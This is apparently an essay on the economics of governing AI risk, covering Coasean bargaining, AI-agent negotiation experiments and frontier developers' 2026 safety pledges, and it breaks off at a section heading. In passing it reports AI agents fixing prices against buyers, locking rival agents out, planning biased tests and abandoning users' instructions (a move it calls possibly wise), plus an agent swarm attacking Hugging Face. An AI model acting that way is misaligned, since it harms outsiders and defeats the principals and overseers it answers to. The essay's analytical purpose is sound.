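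In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the law professor Gillian Hadfield (2026) argues that governments cannot choose sensible rules for advanced AI models while they know little about them beyond what companies choose to disclose. She would have developers register their most advanced models and confidentially report each model's size, training data, test results and known dangers. A model would not have to pass any test to be registered. But business customers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, so the government could quickly halt a model's use by suspending its registration.

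This design provides a good deal of control by imposing a modest duty, and it reaches foreign developers who want to sell in the country. It has less effect on a developer that uses a dangerous model only inside its own company, or on a criminal who has already downloaded a copy.

### What officials don't know

Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument against central direction in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is about particular times and places, such as which ship is half-empty or which machine is idle. No planner can collect it all, and much of it would be out of date by the time it reached him. Prices let people act on it anyway. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, although few of them know why it is scarce.

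This is a strong reason for officials to let a factory choose how to cut its smoke, because its engineers know the cheapest way. It is a weaker reason to let the market determine the amount of smoke, because smoke has no market price. For a rare catastrophe, there may be little local knowledge for a price to reflect. For example, a thousand laboratories that have never leaked a pandemic virus don't each have separate information about how likely a leak is.

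In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz argued that real markets should be compared with alternatives people could actually have. He criticized what he called the nirvana approach, in which a writer concludes that the government should step in because a market falls short of an ideal. For example, a private bargain that achieves 70 percent of the possible gain from dealing with some harm is still better than an agency that achieves 60 percent.

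Demsetz's warning against comparing real institutions with ideal ones applies equally to enthusiasts for automated bargaining. They should not compare real planning boards, with their delays and blunt rules, with imagined AI agents that never misread their users, never collude and can always get a court to enforce their deals.

### Capture and hazards made by states

Even well-informed officials may serve an industry rather than the public. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. He found that American states tended to set stricter weight limits for lorries where lorries competed more directly with railways.

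Free riding helps explain how companies can get safety rules weakened even when the public loses more than they gain. Suppose weakening a rule would save five companies $200 million each and cost 100 million people $20 each. The public would lose twice as much as the companies gained, but each company would spend millions on lobbyists, while hardly anyone would spend an afternoon fighting over $20. Victims have the same trouble organising to vote against a polluter as they do organising to pay him to stop. AI agents could cheaply tell people which rules are costing them money, and might even write their letters, but each person would still gain from leaving the campaign to others.

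The choice of instrument can make capture easier or harder. Weitzman remarked that an agency able to adjust a tax may be more likely to give in to special interests than a legislature that sets a fixed limit. Vague rules carry a similar danger because they give officials more discretion to grant favours.

States also create some of the worst hazards. In 1979, several years after the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992. Here the injurer held all four powers, so it could keep the laboratory open and decide what to disclose.

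Critics of regulation are right to count cases like Sverdlovsk against the state. But these cases give little support to private bargaining, because the people of Sverdlovsk could not have bargained with the army either. A court, a press or a foreign inspector that the army did not control might have helped.

### Communities that make their own rules

Some communities manage shared resources without a market or a distant regulator. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected lasting examples, some of them centuries old. A 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel let each family graze only as many cows on the common pasture as it could feed through the winter. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey drew lots for fishing spots at the start of the season, then moved one spot each day so that everyone got a turn at the best ones. The fishers needed few inspectors,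 because anyone whose turn it was at a good spot would notice if someone else had taken it.

Ostrom found that the lasting arrangements tended to share several conditions. Everyone knew who belonged and where the resource ended. The rules suited local circumstances, and most of those affected had a say in changing them. Monitors were members or answered to them, penalties began small and grew with repeated offences, and people could settle disputes cheaply. The government let the group run its own affairs, and larger systems were built from smaller groups. Other fisheries and irrigation schemes failed where such conditions were missing.

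These examples refute the idea that only private owners or the state can prevent overuse. They also differ from a bargain between strangers, because members met repeatedly and could punish one another. A village that allowed too many cows one summer could correct its rule by allowing fewer the next. The first mistake with a pathogen may be catastrophic and leave no chance to correct the rules, and a light penalty for a first offence gives no protection against that.

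*Governing Hyperobjects*, an essay on the economics of AI regulation, draws on Ostrom to argue that AI is spread too widely through other systems for conventional regulation to contain, and that communities should govern it through shared rules built into software. If AI has no clear boundaries, though, it fails the first of Ostrom's conditions. A group of companies that use the same model could meet more of the conditions, but the group would not include the people a catastrophe would kill.

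### Designs between state and market

Several proposals combine government compulsion with private knowledge. Under Hadfield's proposal for regulatory markets, which she described with Jack Clark in 2023, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private firms to act as regulators. Every AI developer must buy oversight from one of these firms but can choose which. The firms compete to find better and cheaper ways of meeting the government's targets, and lose their licences if they fail to meet them.

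Letting developers choose their own private regulators might give regulation some of the technical skill that governments find hard to hire. But developers have a reason to pick lenient regulators, so the scheme depends on the government noticing which ones are lenient. It can do that for common failures, such as fraud or biased decisions, because every regulator's clients will produce a record of them. If a careless regulator doubles a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, however, its record will probably show no catastrophe for centuries.

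Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, accept Hayek's point that nobody can collect everything firms know. They propose that each firm pay or receive

(its own action − the average action) × a price that depends on the outcome

Suppose three companies spend 2, 4 and 6 on defending a shared computer network, an average of 4. Those below the average pay a set price for each unit of difference, and those above it receive the same price. If the network is badly damaged that year, the price might be 5, so the first company pays 10 and the third receives 10. If the year is quiet, the price might be 1, so the first pays 2 and the third receives 2. A company with private reasons to expect trouble will anticipate a high price and spend more, without telling anyone what it knows. The payments always balance, so the state contributes no money.

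Andrei and Garlappi prove that in their model, the right price is the one a market for the externality would set if one existed. They also show that no other method does better without collecting people's private information. The state must know what it values and how the companies' actions affect the outcome, and it must compel the payments. The scheme suits harms that people can measure and survive. After a catastrophe, the companies that had spent too little might be unable to pay, like any other judgment-proof injurer.

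Insurers could also act as inspectors. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that insurers sometimes audit their customers, enforce safety codes and pay for safety research, but sometimes compete for business by charging and checking too little. For advanced AI, he favours a law that leads the main developers to form a single specialised insurer, preferably one they own jointly, to cover only catastrophic risks. With no competitor to undercut it, the insurer could be strict. He would not let a developer insure itself through a company it owns outright. Trout works for an AI insurance firm, so he has an interest in the idea, but he concedes that it will probably not happen unless the state requires it.

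### Treaties without an enforcer

All these designs depend on a government above the parties. States have no government above them, so when harms cross borders, they are in the same position as the factory's neighbours. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett called a treaty self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Members can punish a country that leaves only by doing less to reduce the harm themselves, and they will do so only as far as it suits them.

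If ten identical countries had the same payoffs as the ten firms in the layoff model, only about three would stay in an agreement. Each member would gain 2 compared with having no treaty, and each of the seven outsiders would gain 6 from the members' efforts, for a total of 48. A treaty among all ten would produce a total gain of 405. Barrett's model, which allows for more varied costs and benefits, gives a similarly discouraging result. A treaty can attract many countries when cooperation adds little to what they would do separately, but few will join when it would add a great deal.

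In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus proposed changing those payoffs through trade penalties. Members would adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries that did not. In the ten-country example, a country gains 31.5 by leaving the full treaty, so a trade penalty above 31.5 would keep it in. Members can also profit from modest tariffs, which makes threatening them more believable than threatening to pollute more. In Nordhaus's simulations, small tariffs supported a large club, although ambitious carbon prices were harder to sustain. He acknowledged that the scheme would require changes to international trade law. It would also work poorly against a large country able to retaliate.

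The Montreal Protocol of 1987 comes closest to a success on this model. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants and spray-can gases that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. This was easier because a few chemical companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes. The American government also estimated that the benefits to the United States, mainly fewer skin cancers, would far exceed the costs even if the country acted alone. To that extent, the treaty fits Barrett's prediction that countries sign up for what they would largely do anyway.

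But the treaty also changed countries' incentives. It restricted trade in the gases with non-members, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Staying out became more costly as more countries joined, the reverse of ordinary free riding. From 1990, richer members paid into a fund that covered poorer members' extra costs, giving poorer countries a reward for joining as well as a penalty for refusing.

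Cheating was also hard to hide. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas, and air measurements later showed that much of it came from eastern China. Emissions fell again after the authorities there acted.

A treaty on dangerous pathogens would have few of these advantages. A small laboratory leaves no trace in the atmosphere, and some of its equipment is also used to make vaccines. Partial membership is also less useful, since a virus that escapes in one country can spread to all of them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a club without governments, in which the leading scientific journals would refuse certain papers unless the laboratory had proof of insurance. Scientists everywhere want to publish in those journals, so the rule could reach countries that had not signed a treaty. It would not reach military laboratories that never publish, and the journals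 have shown little interest in the role. In a 2012 survey of 127 life-science journals, none reported ever having rejected a paper on security grounds.

Advanced AI falls somewhere between these cases. Training the largest models takes specialised chips and large data centres, which are easier for governments to count than laboratories. But a finished model is a file, and copying it across a border is much easier than shipping a cargo of refrigerant.

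## How AI agents bargain in experiments

Demsetz advised comparing real institutions with real alternatives, which for automated bargaining requires measuring how well AI agents bargain now. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models traded with one another in small markets and games. The experiments test different assumptions behind a Coasean bargain, and the assumption that agents can haggle at all has held up best.

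### Second-hand goods and books

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market that the company ran for 69 of its employees in December 2025. Each had $100 to spend. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. AI agents acting for the employees then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees handed over the actual goods. Participants rated the fairness of the deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 favours neither side, and 46 percent said they would pay for such a service.

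The agents carried out many of the steps on Coase's list, from finding a partner to agreeing on terms. But the participants were volunteers who worked together, so hardly anyone needed a court. They had listed more than 500 items, and the number of sales doesn't show how much of the possible gain from trade the agents achieved. Some items may have gone unsold because their owners valued them most, and others because the agents missed a worthwhile trade.

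Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people, but only one run led to real exchanges. In two of the other runs, it randomly assigned each person's agent to Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

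People with the weaker model, Haiku, did not seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for people with Opus. Of the 28 people who had each model once in these two runs, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. If the same is true of bargaining over smoke, a household with a weak agent could not make up for it by telling the agent to be tough, and might never learn that it had settled for too little.

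Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel, tested how well agents knew the people they worked for. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Each person also ranked ten books, and their agent tried to predict the ranking. The agents ordered 61 percent of the pairs of books as their person did, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Anthropic considered this surprisingly good for such a short chat. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about the people they represented.

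Krier's agents would learn about their users over years, so they should do much better than this. But a taste in books is fairly easy to describe, and Shahidi and colleagues expected an agent to have more trouble when a decision involves many considerations. An agent can also understand its user's taste but miss an important fact. In the earlier market, one agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. An agent that underestimates how badly fumes affect a child will seek the wrong price, however well it bargains.

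### One side with a secret

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, studied a harder case than colleagues selling unwanted belongings, who have little reason to deceive one another. In their experiment, a buyer knows the demand for a product and the seller doesn't, and the two negotiate how much the buyer will take and what it will pay. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played 9,840 of these negotiations. They reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gain, before subtracting any cost of delay.

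That is better than Myerson and Satterthwaite's best procedure, which captured 84 percent in the example of the laundry and the factory, but the two results don't conflict. Their theorem applies when both sides' values are hidden, whereas here only the buyer's was. If everyone knows the seller's costs, the buyer can offer to cover them whenever it values the goods more, so every worthwhile deal can go ahead.

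The agents bargained for 2.98 rounds on average, while ideal bargainers would have taken 1.25. Under the experiment's rules, each round of delay shrank the gain, and the agents lost 21 to 34 percent of it to delay. Liang and Xu treat these rules as a stress test, not as an estimate of the actual loss from delay. Two agents can exchange a few extra offers very quickly, so the loss might be negligible in practice.

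Weaker models made the worse mistake of accepting contracts that lost money for one of the parties. The least capable group did this in 19.2 percent of its negotiations, the middle group in 0.6 percent, and the strongest group never. A party that loses money on a contract would have been better off without an agent, so these deals violate the participation constraint. A company can prevent them by having software check the profit before the agent signs. A household would find that harder because its loss may be worse sleep rather than money.

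In these results, the more capable model within one company's family tended to get the larger share of the gain. This pattern was not reliable between companies. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to other companies' models. When both sides used the same model, buyers got an average of 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. Someone choosing an agent would therefore need to know how it does against the other side's agent.

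Instructions also mattered far more than in Anthropic's office. How patient each agent was instructed to be accounted for 90 percent of the differences in the split that the experiment produced by design. Both sides knew these instructions, whereas an employee's order to haggle hard was private. This is some evidence that an instruction gives an agent more bargaining power when the other side can see it, which would give principals a reason to publish instructions that exaggerate their patience.

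### From two agents to twelve

Two agents who want each other's goods only need to agree on terms. Imas and Krishnan tested how AI agents do in larger groups. Each agent started with one good, wanted a different one, and could take one action per round. Small groups did well by bartering, but in groups of 8 to 12 agents the success rate fell below 50 percent.

Few pairs in a large group can swap directly. If wants are random, the chance that the agent who has what you want also wants what you have is 1 in 7 with eight agents and 1 in 11 with twelve. Everyone else needs a chain of trades in which some agents accept goods they don't want in order to pass them on. Imas and Krishnan tried adding a central planner, which helped slightly, and letting agents issue IOUs, which did not help much. The agents never used the IOUs as money. When the agents were given money and an exchange where they could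 post bids and offers, the success rate rose to 100 percent.

Easy communication was therefore not enough to produce trades that would have benefited everyone, even in a very simple setting. Private companies as well as governments can provide a remedy by running exchanges, although the companies rely on the state to enforce contracts. Exchanges also work better for goods such as apples and toothbrushes than for clean air, which everyone on a street has to share.

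### A compromise that never reached a vote

Decisions about shared air bind a whole group, so the voting rule matters. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had copies of a model represent three groups, each instructed to get the most for its own group. One representative chose a plan from a menu, and all three voted on it. If the plan failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

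Ali ran 12 games with GPT-4.1, each in two versions, in which the groups' interests conflicted. Every menu contained exactly one plan that was better than the fallback for all three groups. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited all three groups.

The 22 failures look like the work of holdouts, but the good compromise had reached a final vote only twice. A second experiment, with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, recorded what the representatives had asked for before the vote. These were the options in one game:

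| Plan | Group 1 (makes the proposal) | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by group 2 | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Proposed by group 1 | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Never put forward | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

Group 2 vetoed the proposal, under which it would have lost 9 points, and everyone received the fallback. Most of the 60 games ended the same way. The representatives approved every proposal that helped all three groups, but without extra help the proposer made only 6 such proposals. When Ali showed it how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. Choosing from the menu at random would have produced about 30, so the unaided model did much worse than chance. A stronger model, or a line of arithmetic on the screen, could probably fix this.

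These games could not have revealed true holdouts, because each vote was on a final offer. A representative who refused a good plan would have received the fallback, with no chance of a better plan. The games also left out payments between groups, which are essential to Coase's argument. Group 2 vetoed the plan with the largest total, 181 points, compared with 169 for the plan it had requested. If group 1 could have transferred 26 of its points to group 2, the three groups would have had 51, 59 and 71 points, which is at least as good for each group as the requested plan. A test of Coasean bargaining in groups would need to measure whether agents find such a payment or prevent it by each demanding more.

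### Paying for a shared good

If nobody has a veto, the danger is free riding. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds and could contribute them to a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among its members. If all seven share one pool and contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20. But a contributor gets back only 0.23 of each token it contributes, so each does better by keeping its own. The agents could not talk or sign contracts, but they could choose between two pools, one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish one another.

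OpenAI's early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often free-rode by contributing a quarter of their tokens or less. The o1-mini model did so in 69 percent of its choices and o1-preview in 51 percent. Four ordinary models never did, and one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, gave 18.7 tokens on average. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues concluded that reasoning undermines cooperation, but their evidence is mixed. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, free-rode 7 percent of the time on its lowest reasoning setting, never on the middle one and 30 percent of the time on the highest.

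Developers have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting problem is that the agents had no stated goal. A principal will usually tell his agent to look after his interests, and in this game the payoffs then favour free riding. An agent that understands the game better may contribute less. Agents might instead support rules that make everyone contribute. GPT-4o chose the pool with rewards and punishments 98 percent of the time, while o1-mini chose it 28 percent.

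### Promises and options

Suppose a factory offers to fit a filter designed for a neighbouring laundry and expects to be paid afterwards. Once the factory has spent the money and fitted the filter, the laundry can offer very little for it. Economists call this the hold-up problem, and a factory that foresees this will not fit the filter.

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial version. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for one customer, which raises its value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000, a net gain of $4,000. If the customer offers $1,000 after the seller has spent the money, the seller is better off accepting than getting nothing.

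An option to buy at $15,000 can solve the problem. The customer will use it only if the seller has adapted the machine, and the seller then makes $7,000. But if the customer may let the option lapse and make a new offer, it can offer $1,000 again and the protection disappears. Yao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol play 288 games under each contract, and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people by Hoppe and Schmitz:

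| Contract | Investment predicted by theory | Human pairs in which the seller invested | AI pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | No | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, no later offer allowed | Yes | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, later offer allowed | No | 67.2% | 0% |

The agents understood the game. They answered every question about the rules correctly, and no seller adapted the machine in a version where doing so was unprofitable even with the option. Sellers were also right to expect a low price. When Yao and colleagues separately asked buyers what they would offer for an adapted machine, none offered more than $1,000. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change investment with either option or without a contract. Hoppe and Schmitz's explanation for why people did better is that the contract price gave both sides a sense of what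 they were entitled to.

This supports the earlier worry that easy renegotiation can do harm. The rules of the experiment could prohibit renegotiation, but a court would be unlikely to prevent it, because once the option has lapsed both sides prefer a new deal and neither has a reason to sue. However, each game was played only once, so a buyer lost nothing by pressing a seller for better terms. Reputation systems like those in Krier's scheme might restore some of the investment if future sellers could see how a buyer had behaved.

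### Contracts written by agents

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) let agents write their own agreements. Two copies of a model cross a small board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's colour. Each player has plenty of chips of one colour and none of the other player's, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to use their own chips for each other's steps. Without a contract, the models failed to keep an average of 32 percent of these promises, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the small model Qwen-3-30B.

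In one version, software turned the agreed terms into code and made the payments automatically. The six models' average joint score rose from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language and a separate model judged whether it covered each step. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in 79 percent of games with contracts in code, 61 percent with no contract and 46 percent with ordinary-language contracts. Agents with ordinary-language contracts proposed and accepted fewer further trades, often because they thought the contract already gave them what they needed.

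On other boards, one player could finish alone and score 70 points, while the other would score nothing without help. Together they could have scored 140, so the weaker player could have paid for help and left both better off. Without contracts, no model achieved this. With contracts written in code, the weaker player's score rose by 68 percent but the stronger player's did not rise significantly, partly because the agents often just promised to pay for the same number of squares. Either the stronger player was generous or it failed to work out how much it could have charged. If it failed to work this out, a better model would find more of these deals and keep more of the gain.

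Wyse and colleagues ran most models once per board, and the agreements in their experiment were unusually easy to enforce. Code can transfer chips or money held in escrow without a court, but it can shut down a factory's furnace only if the factory's owner has first agreed to give it control.

### Agreements at other people's expense

Agents that bargain well with one another can harm everyone else. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price and resold it, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they could not talk directly, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public list.

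Low transaction costs helped the sellers strike a deal that made all of them better off at the expense of the buyers, who had no part in it. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to a harm that falls on outsiders. The harm was still mild, since the buyers only overpaid and could be refunded. None of the experiments involved a deal that might kill somebody, an injurer who could not pay for a catastrophe, or victims who were not yet born. The stakes were points, tokens and a few dollars, and success in these experiments is not evidence that agents could bargain safely over a pathogen.

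### What better models might fix

Some of the failures already look temporary. Anthropic gave three agents control of the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs per model either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had used force. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents set up a small institution without any state involved, holding a contest to choose the language, and the losers accepted the result. The winner of one contest had planned to suggest tests that looked neutral but favoured its language. The losers also abandoned their users' instructions, though this may have been wise.

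Agents have also become better at sharing information. When Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the right option about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for other models. In *CooperBench* (2026), an earlier test of joint programming, pairs of agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 25 percent of tasks. Agents that can't pool what they know will also miss good deals, although neither test involves bargaining over a price. Loss-making contracts and overlooked compromises are probably errors of the same kind, since an agent that avoided them would serve its own principal better.

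It is less clear that greater ability will stop similar agents from doing the same thing at once. In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents could talk, yet they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. In another test, agents shared a system with limited capacity, and in one run they submitted 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Agents with different users and underlying models should behave less alike. A shared forum might also help them agree on rules for taking turns, if they are inclined to use it.

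An agent that bargains perfectly for its principal may still engage in free riding, hold-up and price-fixing. This is clearest in the hold-up games, where two very recent models behaved exactly as the theory predicts and created less value than people had. The problem Myerson and Satterthwaite described, in which neither side knows the other's value, can also arise with perfect agents, although none of these experiments tested it.

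Some of these failures can be addressed without a government. A private exchange can organise trade, an escrow service can hold money, and firms that deal with one another repeatedly can keep records of who behaved badly. People will use such services when they expect to gain from them. But a free rider gains by staying out, and the sellers who fixed their prices would not pay for a service that stopped them. Protecting their buyers would require a rule that binds the sellers without their consent.

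## Voluntary agreements among AI developers

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Their chief executives can reach one another within hours, and the companies can easily afford to draft a contract. If easy negotiation were enough to control a catastrophic risk, these companies should be able to control it without help from AI agents. In 2026, several of their leaders said AI was advancing too fast to be safe, and the companies made a series of public pledges.

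### From a promise to pause to the White House accord

Anthropic made the firmest early promise. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards models would need at each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

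Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July. If every developer made the same exception, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

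In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The letter said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter did not call for a pause.

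Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that safety work needed time to catch up. He also pointed to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

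- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like that of an employee.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also endorsed the plan, but he thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it began in an internal test.

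On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. None of them limits how fast a company may develop its models.

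### What the companies have done since

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal tools. They may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, subject to redactions. However, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a report by TechCrunch, says that evaluators on the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish. According to the same report, OpenAI had promised a scheme but had not yet put it in place.

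The accord has so far produced mainly deadlines, so it is too early to judge whether the companies have carried it out. Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that, after the meeting, the White House said the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

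In November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own development, and pacing of the frontier in general. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

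### Who is missing from the deal

A catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in these pledges, possibly billions of them. Hugging Face, for example, was not a party to the test whose agents attacked it. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, which shareholders elect. The people at risk have no vote on the committee and no contract they could sue under.

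In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze every company's position would benefit the leader most. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the terms, but it does not show that the present speed is safe.

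### What rivals can observe

A developer can see what its rivals release but not what they are training. Evaluators embedded in each company are meant to monitor that training, and they could do so without revealing trade secrets, since rivals need to know only whether the company is keeping its promise.

The first results show how hard it would be to verify a joint speed limit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI was speeding up research at the company, which any speed limit would have to take into account. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and describe what kind of evidence was missing,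 but rivals have to take METR's word for the rest. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even an honest evaluator with full access may be unable to give the clear yes or no that a joint limit would need.

Early detection can nevertheless give developers a reason to keep an agreement that no court enforces. Suppose several developers agree to pause for six months. The pause is worth 3 to each of them because it makes a ruinous accident less likely, and each month's head start over the others is worth 1. If the others would discover cheating only at the end, a developer that cheats gains 6 and still gets some benefit from their restraint. If an evaluator would report the cheating after one month and the others would then resume work, the developer gains only 1 and loses most of the benefit of the pause. Evaluators could therefore make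 such an agreement work among developers who all take the danger seriously, but a developer that thought the pause was worth only 0.5 would still cheat to get the one-month head start.

### What a defector loses

Signatories risk little by breaking the accord. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, it imposes no penalties, puts no federal agency in charge of compliance and names no auditors. President Trump called it "morally binding". The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a company that lied about keeping its pledge, but probably not against one that openly withdrew.

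Amodei relies more on reputation, through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This may well spread practices that require little sacrifice and are easy to see. There is less reason to expect it to sustain a pause that requires a large sacrifice, and Anthropic's own history is discouraging. In February it dropped its promise to pause, and by Karpf's account it was leading the industry in September. One case proves little, but any commercial penalty was too small to keep Anthropic from leading.

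### Those who stay out

A slowdown would need the cooperation of some people who have rejected it. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). This is a reasonable answer for dangers that a company can see in its own product and whose cost it would bear. It is weaker for a catastrophe that would mostly harm others, especially if a delay would let a rival overtake the company.

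Trump objects on competitive grounds, and Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He has also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy". His administration prefers what he called "tremendous self-policing", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Chinese newspaper Global Times saw Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance.

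The argument about winning has force against a slowdown by American companies alone. Anthropic has warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. The argument has less force against a slowdown that China joined, but that would require each government to believe the other's promise, which is the commitment problem between rival states.

An agreement among only some AI developers gives little protection when any developer outside it can cause a catastrophe. If the members slow down, it also lets the outsiders pull ahead, which gives the members a reason to speed up again.

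### Why an agreement to slow down may be illegal

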